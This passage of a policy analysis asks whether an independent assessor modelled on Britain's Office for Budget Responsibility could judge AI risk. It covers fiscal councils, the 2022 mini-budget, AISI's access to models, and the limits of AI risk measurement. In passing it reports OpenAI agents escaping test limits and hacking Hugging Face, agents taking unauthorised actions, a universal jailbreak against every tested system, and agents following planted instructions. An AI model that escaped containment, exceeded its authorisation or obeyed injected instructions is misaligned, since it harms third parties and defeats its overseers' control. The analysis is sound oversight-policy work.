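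Two studies by economists working with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) look more directly at fiscal councils. *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014), by Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda, found that budgets were stronger where the council was independent of politics, produced or checked forecasts, monitored a fiscal rule and had a strong presence in public debate. Having a council was not enough on its own. *The Rise of Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2018), by Roel Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, found that European Union governments with a fiscal council made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and kept to their fiscal rules more often.

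These are correlations, and it is hard to show causation. A country whose politicians already tolerate scrutiny is more likely to create a strong fiscal council, and also more likely to borrow prudently without one. Comparing the same country before and after does not fully solve the problem, because the political change that creates the council may also change the budgets. In Britain, the same election led to both the OBR and a chancellor determined to cut the deficit. The European evidence is somewhat better, since EU law from 2013 required euro-area governments to have an independent monitor even if they did not want one. But the law took effect alongside tighter fiscal rules and during the recovery from a debt crisis, and either could explain some of the improvement.

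### The mini-budget of September 2022

The closest thing to an experiment came in 2022, when a British government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Liz Truss became Prime Minister on 6 September, and on 23 September her Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year, on top of an expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. The OBR had offered to prepare a forecast to go with the announcement, but he chose to go ahead without one.

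In the weeks before the mini budget, the OBR had already forecast much of the bad news. Its internal forecast, later released in *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget*, showed a year-long recession and borrowing that averaged £21.8 billion a year more than in its March forecast. Using the latest market prices would have added another £9 billion a year. Lenders could not see these figures when they heard about the tax cuts.

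The pound fell to a record low against the dollar the following Monday. Within days the interest rate on 30-year government bonds, known as gilts, had risen by more than a percentage point. Falling gilt prices left many pension funds short of cash, so they sold gilts, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying gilts to stop the fall. Kwarteng abandoned his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax on 3 October. Truss dismissed him on 14 October, and three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the remaining tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. Hunt published his plans on 17 November with an OBR forecast. Hughes recalled that the OBR had to write the forecast so quickly that it ran to only 60 pages.

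Curtice and colleagues see the episode as strong evidence of the OBR's value. Hughes believes that a forecast on the day, or soon after, would have removed much of the uncertainty that followed. They may well be right, but too many things happened at once for the episode to prove it. The tax cuts were very large and inflation was high. The Bank had announced plans to sell gilts the day before, and forced selling by pension funds made the fall in gilt prices worse. An OBR forecast would have shown borrowing rising steeply, so prices might have fallen even if Kwarteng had published one.

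The episode is better evidence that leaving out a forecast can alarm lenders once they have come to expect one. After 12 years of independent OBR forecasts, lenders noticed that one was missing and had reason to suspect the worst. A new AI assessor would have no such history, so for its first few years companies and ministers could probably do without its report with few consequences.

### The fiscal lock

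Labour won the July 2024 election promising that no government would repeat the mini-budget. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 added section 4A, known as the fiscal lock, to the 2011 Act. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to Parliament, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a report. The Charter sets the threshold at 1% of GDP in any one financial year, now roughly £30 billion, for a single measure or several combined. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, so a government facing a new pandemic could pay people's wages without waiting for a report.

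If ministers announce such a measure without first asking the OBR for a report, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee that it believes the measure is fiscally significant, and then prepare a report as soon as practicable. Hughes told MPs that Kwarteng's tax cuts would have triggered the lock.

Under Section 4A, a chancellor can still announce the tax cut and ask Parliament to pass it, but can't avoid an official estimate of its consequences. The lock is slow, however. Chote pointed out that a forecast depends on several departments with work of their own, so the OBR cannot start an eight-week process whenever it likes. In 2022 the Bank had to intervene after only five days. But the OBR could notify the Committee within hours, so lenders would at least know that a forecast was coming. For an AI version, the natural trigger would be a model's release.

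### Do the forecasts have too much influence?

Critics of the OBR do not doubt that publication changes conduct. They think it changes conduct too much, and in the wrong way.

The events of March 2025 illustrate their complaint. In October 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had left herself £9.9 billion of "headroom", the margin by which she was expected to meet her main target in 2029-30. By March the OBR was forecasting that she would miss the target by £4.1 billion. Reeves announced cuts to welfare and other spending that restored the headroom to exactly £9.9 billion. After Labour MPs rebelled, the government dropped much of the welfare package that summer.

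No forecast is precise enough to justify changing policy to protect a small amount of headroom. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, illustrated the problem to the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026) inquiry in March 2026. The government raises and spends roughly £1.5 trillion a year, so if revenue is 1% lower than forecast and spending is 1% higher, borrowing rises by about £30 billion, three times the headroom that Reeves was protecting.

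Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, makes a harsher version of this argument. Every six months, he writes, the chancellor gets either a "war chest" or a "black hole" from the forecast, and the swings between them are largely random. Running costs and staff are hard to cut, so governments respond to the swings by starting and stopping investment, which wastes money. Davies thinks the OBR has failed, and points out that fiscal outcomes have been much worse since 2010.

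Davies's before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the OBR's comparison with the Treasury, because a pandemic and two energy shocks also came after 2010. His point about investment is harder to dismiss, but there is some evidence against it. Hughes said that public investment had risen from 1.5% to 2.8% of GDP over ten years. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation, told MPs that the target now constraining the Chancellor covers day-to-day spending but not investment. Davies's account probably fits earlier fiscal rules better than the present ones.

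Lydia Prieg, chief economist of the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, asked whether an unelected body should have a "veto-type role" over an elected chancellor. Economists disagree about how much growth a policy will bring, and the OBR tends to choose values from the middle of the research. A chancellor who favours a respectable minority view therefore gets no credit for it in the forecast. The forecast also does not show the benefit of spending that prevents problems 20 years later. Prieg would return the forecast to the Treasury and have a committee of perhaps nine economists scrutinise it and publish their disagreements. A chancellor whose assumptions even a third of them found reasonable could go ahead with some expert support.

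There is good evidence that the Treasury has tailored policies to the forecast. When the OBR explained in 2022 how it would count the effects of policies on growth, the Treasury and other departments sent it so many proposals that Hughes felt "overwhelmed". The OBR counted 19 of them over the next few years, but only six would have met the 0.1% threshold it later adopted. Chote remembered that in ten years no official had brought him a paper admitting that an earlier policy was working less well than expected. Ben Clift, a political economist at the University of Warwick who has written a book about the OBR, said that other plans never leave the Treasury because officials expect the OBR to be unimpressed.

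Defenders of the OBR first reply that a chancellor can ignore it. Chote told MPs that the IMF counts about 55 fiscal councils, of which 42 recommend policies, which the OBR does not do. Only two councils produce binding forecasts and only one can hold up a budget, and the OBR does neither. Curtice compared the OBR to a football referee and said that "if the Chancellor disagrees with the referee, she can take the penalty anyway". Douglas Elmendorf, who used to run the equivalent body for the United States Congress, described a similar limit in May at the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026) hearing on other countries. He said his office had influence because people found its estimates credible, but when congressional leaders asked whether they could do something, he told them it was up to them.

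John Glen, a former Treasury minister, said that after 2022 a chancellor knows that defying the OBR would be so damaging that its forecast is in effect final. Clift largely agreed. He thought a chancellor could have rejected a forecast and explained why in the early 2010s, when borrowing was cheap, but none did, and he doubted that one could now.

Chancellors have this legal freedom but hardly ever use it. The defenders' better argument is that chancellors constrain themselves. Hughes blamed the volatility on tiny margins and on ministers who treat a near miss as a disaster. He said Britain's rules are much like those of other rich countries.

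The Budget of October 2026 fits his explanation. The OBR cut the government's headroom by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion, after conflict in the Middle East, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). A cut of that size would have used up most of the headroom Reeves had in 2024. The new Chancellor, John Healey, had more headroom and let it shrink. Freedman's *The icebergs ahead* (2026) observes that Healey avoided unpopular tax rises and put off the harder decisions until 2027.

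The Treasury Committee reported on 23 September 2026 and sided with the defenders. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said the OBR's forecasts become more important when government spending operates on "razor-thin margins". She called this a feature of chancellors' decisions, not overreach by the OBR. However, the Committee accepted the complaint about short-term thinking. It recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would show more of the benefit of slow-acting policies but would not count towards the fiscal targets. At the start of October, the page for its *The OBR* inquiry listed no government response.

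### The warnings that ministers ignore

The OBR's other publications get a very different reception. Jessop and Clift, who disagree about much else, both praised its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* report, which looks up to 50 years ahead. Hughes told MPs that the government's reply had shrunk from more than 100 pages to a "cursory" 10 to 20, and that Parliament did not debate it. He said he had spent much of his term watching risks from earlier reports come true.

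One of those risks was expensive gas. Clift recalled the 2023 report's estimate that three more price shocks like that of 2022 would cost the state over twice as much by 2050 as all the investment needed to decarbonise the economy. When he raised this in March 2026, with energy prices again in the news, Glen replied that it did not help anyone make choices now.

Since 2021 the OBR has also published a traffic-light assessment of the public finances, most of which is amber or red. Hughes had never seen a journalist or an MP take any notice of it. Fuel duty is an even clearer example. Official policy is to raise it with inflation, so the OBR must assume in its central forecast that it will rise. The OBR also shows how much revenue the government will lose if it doesn't, but chancellors have kept freezing the duty.

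Ministers respond to the main forecast and shelve the other documents. Independence cannot explain this, because the same economists write them all and publish them under the same Act. The main forecast differs because it tests the government against a target that the Chancellor has announced and called non-negotiable. Its readers also include investors who lend to the government every week, can sell its bonds within minutes, and lose money if they misjudge its finances. A warning about 2070 has no such target, and few lenders would sell a bond because of it.

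A target might have little effect without pressure from lenders, because ministers can change it. Hughes calculated that the average British fiscal rule of the last ten years had lasted 1.8 years, and that none had lasted long enough for anyone to check it against the actual figures. Chote described the result as a ratchet, in which governments spend the extra money when the forecast improves and loosen the target when it worsens, so debt keeps rising.

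An assessment of AI risk would at first resemble the 50-year report much more than the Budget forecast. It would deal with uncertain harms that may be some years away. No minister has set a target for it to test, and nobody's loan depends on it.

### Who would react to a bad AI assessment?

Investors are the obvious substitute for lenders, but they might not sell when an assessor reports that a model is dangerous. They do move fast when they fear for profits. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply. But a dangerous model is also a capable one, so if an assessor reported that a model could break into well-defended computer networks, some investors would take that as a reason to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have also raised most of their money privately, so for much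 of their history they had no daily share price that could fall in response to a report.

Lenders react to a bad budget because they stand to lose from it. Most people who would suffer from a serious AI accident have no contract with the developer. If an assessor thinks a model could help somebody make a virus, a company that uses the model to write software gains little by switching to a weaker one. It has much more reason to care about faults that would hurt its own business, such as leaking customers' data.

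Even then the evidence is discouraging. In September 2025 AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen roughly tenfold since January. Those downloads came before the report, so they do not show that customers ignored it, but they did follow months of publicity about DeepSeek's security.

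Insurers look more promising, since they pay when things go wrong. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. They worried that they could not predict the losses, a problem an independent assessor might reduce. If insurers charged more to cover a model with a poor assessment, its developer would pay more every year, much as a government does when its interest rate rises. So far, however, insurers are reacting to general uncertainty, not to findings about a particular model. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no use for an assessment. And no insurer could cover the worst outcomes, which would bankrupt both it and the developer.

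Other governments have acted, though mostly for reasons of national security. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Neither Britain nor America has shown that it would treat one of its own leading AI companies the same way. A foreign government may also oppose the assessor, as the White House did over AISI's access to new models.

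Voters can punish ministers for breaking a promise only if it is clear what the ministers promised, and the government has set itself no limit on AI risk that an assessor could find it had broken. The nearest equivalents are the thresholds that AI developers write for themselves. METR judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which is the sort of finding the OBR makes about a chancellor's targets. But voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. A developer can also rewrite its thresholds more easily than a chancellor can rewrite fiscal targets, because the developer does not need a vote in the Commons.

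The government could create some of the missing pressure, because it is a large customer for AI. Ministers could promise that no public body would buy a model with a known serious fault until its developer had fixed it. An assessor could report whether they were keeping the promise, and a developer that wanted contracts with hospitals and tax offices would lose money from a bad report. The pressure would be weak on a company that earns most of its revenue in America, and ministers who badly wanted a particular model might drop the promise as readily as their predecessors have dropped fiscal rules.

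## How would an AI assessor get information held by private companies?

An assessor needs information before it can write a report for customers, insurers and voters to react to. Section 9 of the 2011 Act largely meets this need for the OBR by giving it a right of access, at any reasonable time, to all the "Government information" it may reasonably require for its main duty. The OBR can also demand help or an explanation from anyone who holds or is accountable for that information. For example, it can ask for a spreadsheet and then make the official in charge justify the assumptions in it. But the Act defines Government information as information held by ministers or government departments, which excludes the records of private companies.

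### How the OBR gets its data

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has agreed a memorandum of understanding with the Treasury, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). The OBR, which lists a version from November 2023, says the memorandum covers what each body is responsible for, how they coordinate the forecast and how they share information.

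A forecast goes through several rounds. The Budget Responsibility Committee first drafts a forecast of the economy, including wages, prices and employment. HMRC puts those figures into its models of each tax, the Department for Work and Pensions does the same for pensions and benefits, and both send back their results. OBR staff question the officials who ran the models, and the Committee decides which assumptions to change. The new tax and spending figures alter the economic forecast, so the process repeats. In the last weeks before the Budget, the Treasury adds its planned measures, with costings for the OBR to scrutinise.

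The departments have good reason to cooperate, because withholding figures would delay their own government's Budget. The OBR also benefits from information about companies without having to ask them for it, because tax law requires companies to report their profits to HMRC, which uses those returns to forecast corporation tax.

The OBR's right of access has failed at least once. In October 2024, an OBR review of its March 2024 forecast found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' budgets for the coming year. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, said the information would have led to a materially different judgement. Section 9 entitled the OBR to those figures, but the OBR did not know they existed and so could not ask for them.

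### What the same clause would give an AI assessor

A power copied from section 9 would let an AI assessor see AISI's test results, the government's emergency plans and its contracts for AI in public services. It would also cover intelligence on misuse, unless another law prevented disclosure. That would be enough for the audit of preparedness that Policy Exchange proposed, but not for assessing a frontier model, because the developer holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training records, internal test results and incident logs. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes as beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

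*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone use the same three terms for the levels of access a tester can have to a model. A tester with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access includes the weights and other internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two.

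Some risks cannot be found by examining the model alone. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) argued that early access to models could not replace reports from developers, because the government lacked the expertise to run some of the companies' tests and some facts about a model cannot be learned by using it. A report could also arrive before the company had finished training. The paper proposed that developers describe their tests and results, the computing power they used and the chips that supplied it, ideally at least a month before training began and again a month before release.

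Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, supports their argument. The company reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before its staff began using it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored use inside the company. An outside tester given a few days with a copy of the model could easily have missed it, so an assessor would need the company's logs to find it.

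Britain also depends on companies to report accidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to ask the minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate.

### What AISI gets by agreement

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, developers agreed to let AISI test their models before release. By the following year, there were reports that AISI could not get access to some of the models, and Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was concerned about this.

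Access seems to have improved after that. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. That month it published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

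The American government then became the main obstacle. That June, Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive from the US Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The restrictions cut off foreign users, and Washington lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that the two companies now needed government approval for the partners given their most restricted models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

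On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1 (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked those launches to the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI.

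The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) explains that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. That is a reasonable concern if a model can find unknown flaws in software. But a senior official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration reversed its position in October. This restored AISI's access, but AISI could lose it again if the administration changes its mind.

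### A legal power to demand information

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the loss of Mythos 5.1 that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". Parliament could require developers to hand over documents and give access to their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such a power among the ten gaps it identifies. The report Mulani and Whittlestone propose would be a sensible minimum for developers to provide, since companies already produce most of what it would contain.

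A British law might have helped in September, when the White House made a request but, as far as anyone has reported, did not issue a legal order. OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that British law obliged them to share the models. The law would have helped much less in June, when the Commerce Department issued a directive, because an American company that receives contradictory orders from two governments will probably obey the one that can shut it down.

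The power to require information would work best on companies with staff or revenue in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. But a London office may not hold the parent company's test results, so the power would have to cover the whole corporate group.

A developer with no presence in Britain could refuse to hand over information. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its demands for information. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyers said it would not pay. A Chinese AI developer could respond in the same way. Blocking its website might punish the developer, but the assessor would still not have its training records.

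Information about openly released models is even harder to get. If the developer is abroad, an assessor could demand it from British companies that host or adapt the model, but those companies would know little about how the model was trained.

A duty to disclose may also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a company that must hand over every worrying test result can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. Mulani and Whittlestone raised this problem and suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, perhaps with some protection from liability. They proposed a voluntary scheme partly because they thought compulsory reporting might reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared.

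### Access as a condition of sale

Britain could instead refuse to let a company sell a model until the assessor had received the required information. It licenses medicines in roughly this way. A drug company with no office in Britain still has to supply its trial data to get a licence. Britain could therefore enforce the rule against a foreign AI developer that wanted British customers without having to collect a fine abroad.

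Britain is a fairly small market, however, and a company might prefer to release its models there late or not at all. British businesses would then lose access to the best models, and so might the people who defend hospitals and banks against cyberattacks. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-handling model from the European Union, a much larger market, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation.

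The condition would also miss some of the models that matter most. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, so a rule about British sales would not have obliged it to give AISI the model. The rule also would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, and it might not cover open-weight models, because their developers may not sell anything. Parliament could stop cloud companies from offering an unassessed open-weight model in Britain, but people could still download it and run it themselves.

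The United States can set stricter conditions because so many of the developers are American. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. But *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reported in August that the American government's security review would cover only models whose developers keep tight control of them, which leaves out open models.

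### Access by contract

The deepest outside access that developers have announced comes from contracts. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, on 15 October 2026, that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

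In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement deals better with the problem the OBR had in 2024. Someone who works inside a company may come across a worrying message or an abandoned test that no outsider would have known to ask for, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope has to decide in advance where to look. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that more than one organisation can examine the company, so a mistake by one is less likely to go unnoticed, at least where their scopes overlap. METR works with both companies and may be able to compare them, if their confidentiality rules allow it.

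METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners are placed in a bank by law and the bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. A British assessor could seek the same terms as METR, and AISI already has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. But American officials would see the assessor as part of a foreign government, so Washington could object even if Anthropic agreed to host it.

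The assessor can contract with a developer that has no British office, but only if the developer is willing, and a Chinese company that earns nothing in Britain has little reason to sign. If a model is openly released, the assessor can download the weights and run white-box tests without a contract. It would still lack the training records, and it could not start testing until the model was public.

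The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used this freedom to test two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Tests on closed models therefore give a few months' warning of what anyone will be able to download. If AISI lost access to American models, it would also lose much of its warning about Chinese ones.

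### Goodwill or compulsion

An assessor that needs a company's permission has a reason to soften its criticism of that company. AISI's record only weakly supports this worry. In August 2026 it published findings about unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that reflected poorly on both companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI four weeks after AISI's report on Mythos 5. This was probably not retaliation, because Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access to the model. OpenAI had also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release, despite similar criticism.

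A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic over the loss of Mythos 5.1, and said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". The statement came from a press office, not from AISI's scientists, and may have been ordinary diplomacy. But a department that expects to ask a company for its next model also has little to gain from quarrelling with it in public.

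Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

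AISI is better placed than the Gujarat auditors because companies do not pay its wages. But the Gujarat result is a warning about contracts in which a developer chooses its own assessor. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but requiring developers to hire auditors does not make those auditors independent.

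Compulsion can also make people less willing to share information voluntarily. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to remain without regulatory powers partly because it feared that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's position as a trusted partner of the companies. When America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report dangerous mistakes, many held back because they feared that it would use the reports to punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over running the scheme the next year. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and has since received well over a million reports.

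A public body can have a regulator's power to demand information without having its other powers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, for example, can require people to give evidence about a crash, but can only recommend changes to an airline or manufacturer. An AI assessor with a similar power might keep more goodwill from companies than one that could also halt a release. It would still need a court or another public body to penalise companies that refused to provide information.

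The OBR avoids the dilemma because HMRC compels taxpayers to supply the information. An AI Act could copy that arrangement by making developers report training runs, test results and serious incidents to a government department. A clause like section 9 would then be useful, because much of what the assessor needed would be Government information. The assessor could keep its voluntary agreements for deeper work, such as placing staff inside a company. The department might ask for too little, especially if it also promoted AI, so the Act itself would need to list what developers must report.

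The assessor would still be unable to compel foreign developers that sell nothing in Britain to share information. The American government may hold some of it, since the AI task force in Washington said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Britain could ask to see those reports, but it would again be relying on goodwill, in this case from the American government.

An assessor can at least publish a list of the models it asked to test and the companies that refused, without any foreign government or developer having to agree. If AISI had been required to publish this list in September, the public would not have had to learn from a newspaper that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch.

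## Can AI risk be assessed and checked as public finances are?

An assessor with full access to every model and company record would still have to use what it found to judge the danger. The public would then need a way to tell whether its judgements were any good. The OBR provides one for its own forecasts by publishing them and later comparing them with what happened.

This works because other bodies have already settled most of what people could argue about. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) keeps the accounts and decides what counts as public borrowing. The government's main target is a sum of money in a specified year. The actual figures come out every year, and the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (June 2026) compared those for 2024-25 with the forecasts.

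The public accounts are less certain than they look, because the ONS can revise its figures and change how it classifies organisations. It recently revised its figures for average working hours, which changed estimates of how much British productivity slowed after the financial crisis. If it reclassified the water companies as part of the public sector, measured borrowing would probably rise even though nobody had borrowed any more. But the OBR does not make these decisions, so it cannot improve its forecasting record by changing what counts as borrowing.

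### From a forecast to a probability

Alongside its forecasts, the OBR estimates the chance that the government will meet its fiscal target. The central forecast in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (28 October 2026) was a surplus of £15 billion in 2029-30, the year by which revenue has to cover day-to-day spending. According to the OBR's *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts?*, the outturn is as likely to be above a central forecast as below it. A central forecast of exactly zero would therefore have meant a 50% chance of meeting the target. With a forecast surplus of £15 billion, the OBR put the chance at 56%.

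To get from £15 billion to 56%, the OBR has to estimate how wrong its forecast might be. *Evaluating forecast uncertainty with stochastic simulations* (Steel, 2021) sets out the method. It starts with equations fitted to past data, in which growth, interest rates, the deficit and other quantities each depend on their own recent values and on one another's. The equations never fit exactly, and economists call the unexplained remainder in each period a shock. A computer picks past shocks at random and feeds them through the equations to produce one possible future. It keeps the shocks from each period together, so a slump in growth comes with whatever happened to borrowing at the same time. It repeats this thousands of times.

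The OBR shifts the whole spread of results so that its midpoint matches the central forecast. The midpoint therefore depends on the forecasters' judgement, while the width is still based on history, as the OBR's *Using stochastic simulations to produce fan charts* explains. The OBR then counts the simulated futures in which the government had its surplus in 2029-30, which came to 56% of the total.

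Readers can roughly reproduce that figure because the OBR also publishes the range around its forecast. It sees a 60% chance that the 2029-30 result will lie between a deficit of £70 billion and a surplus of £100 billion, or within £85 billion of the central forecast. In a normal distribution, the middle 60% of outcomes lie within 0.84 standard deviations of the centre, so one standard deviation is about £100 billion. The £15 billion margin is therefore 0.15 standard deviations, which gives a 56% chance of a surplus. The OBR says a safer target would need a surplus of £25 billion for a 60% chance or £50 billion for 70%, and the same calculation gives roughly those amounts. If the Chancellor froze fuel duty again, the margin would fall to £10 billion and the chance to about 54%.

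The estimate depends somewhat on which period of history it is based on. Since 2010, the median error in the OBR's borrowing forecasts three years ahead has been £34 billion. A bell curve based on that figure would be about half as wide as the simulated distribution and would put the chance of meeting the target nearer 61%. Steel preferred the simulations because they draw on a longer and probably more typical run of shocks. But the government has a large chance of missing its target under either method, so the choice between them hardly changes the conclusion.

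Past data can't show the effect of a kind of shock that has never happened. In March 2020 the OBR published a range that should have contained borrowing 80% of the time, but the pandemic pushed borrowing far outside it. The OBR also leaves some effects out of its central forecast because it cannot estimate their size. In October it judged that the Employment Rights Act would probably reduce what the economy could produce, but it made no adjustment. The forecast therefore treats the effect as zero, and readers can learn of the expected loss only from the text.

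### What an AI assessor can measure

Most of the important effects of AI are still like that one. The available evidence comes from capability tests, safeguard tests, incident counts and expert judgement, none of which provides a measure equivalent to the current budget.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In its Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. On tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to make a model help with something it should refuse. AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works across many harmful requests, for every system it tested. It took an expert 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven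 hours to break another released six months later.

AISI also found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI group would have.

AISI gave a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 for that result. The interval accounts for chance differences in who took part in the study. It does not cover whether someone with a feasible protocol could make the virus, would want to, or would be caught first. The error bars on AISI's charts show only how much a model's score might vary if AISI ran the test again. AISI warned that its work "should not be read as a forecast", and its summary gives no probability that any of these abilities will cause serious harm.

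Incident counts come closer to measuring harm, since they include events such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. But companies have no general duty to report such events, a gap that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included in its list of ten. If the count doubled next year, nobody could tell whether incidents had become more common or companies were reporting more of them.

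Experts therefore have to use judgement to estimate harm from test scores, and they disagree. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), noted continuing disputes over what the risks are and how likely they are. The International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, describes these disputes in words. Its second edition, published in February 2026, treated a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as all plausible. It described the range of expert opinion on loss of control without settling on a probability.

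*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five futures. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. GO-Science put the likelihood of each future outside the report's scope, arguing that nobody can remove this kind of uncertainty by collecting data or calculating probabilities. The scenarios also overlap, and the world could move from one to another, so it would be hard to say what a percentage referred to. Steel described a similar difficulty with the OBR's own scenarios, such as those for energy prices, but the OBR publishes its scenarios alongside a probability.

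Ministers have to decide how much to spend on biosecurity, and any amount they choose implies a guess about the danger. An assessor could reasonably decline to give a number, because people may trust a figure more than the evidence justifies, but a minister would then make the estimate privately.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose one assessor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The difference matters for policy because, over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% on the first estimate and about 40% on the second.

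Now suppose that ten years pass without one. The probability of that was 0.90 (0.99 to the tenth power) if the true figure was 1%, and 0.60 (0.95 to the tenth power) if it was 5%. Ten quiet years are therefore only 1.5 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would end the decade 60% confident in the lower one.

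| Years without a catastrophe | Probability if the yearly chance is 1% | Probability if it is 5% | How far the record favours 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 7.9 to 1 |
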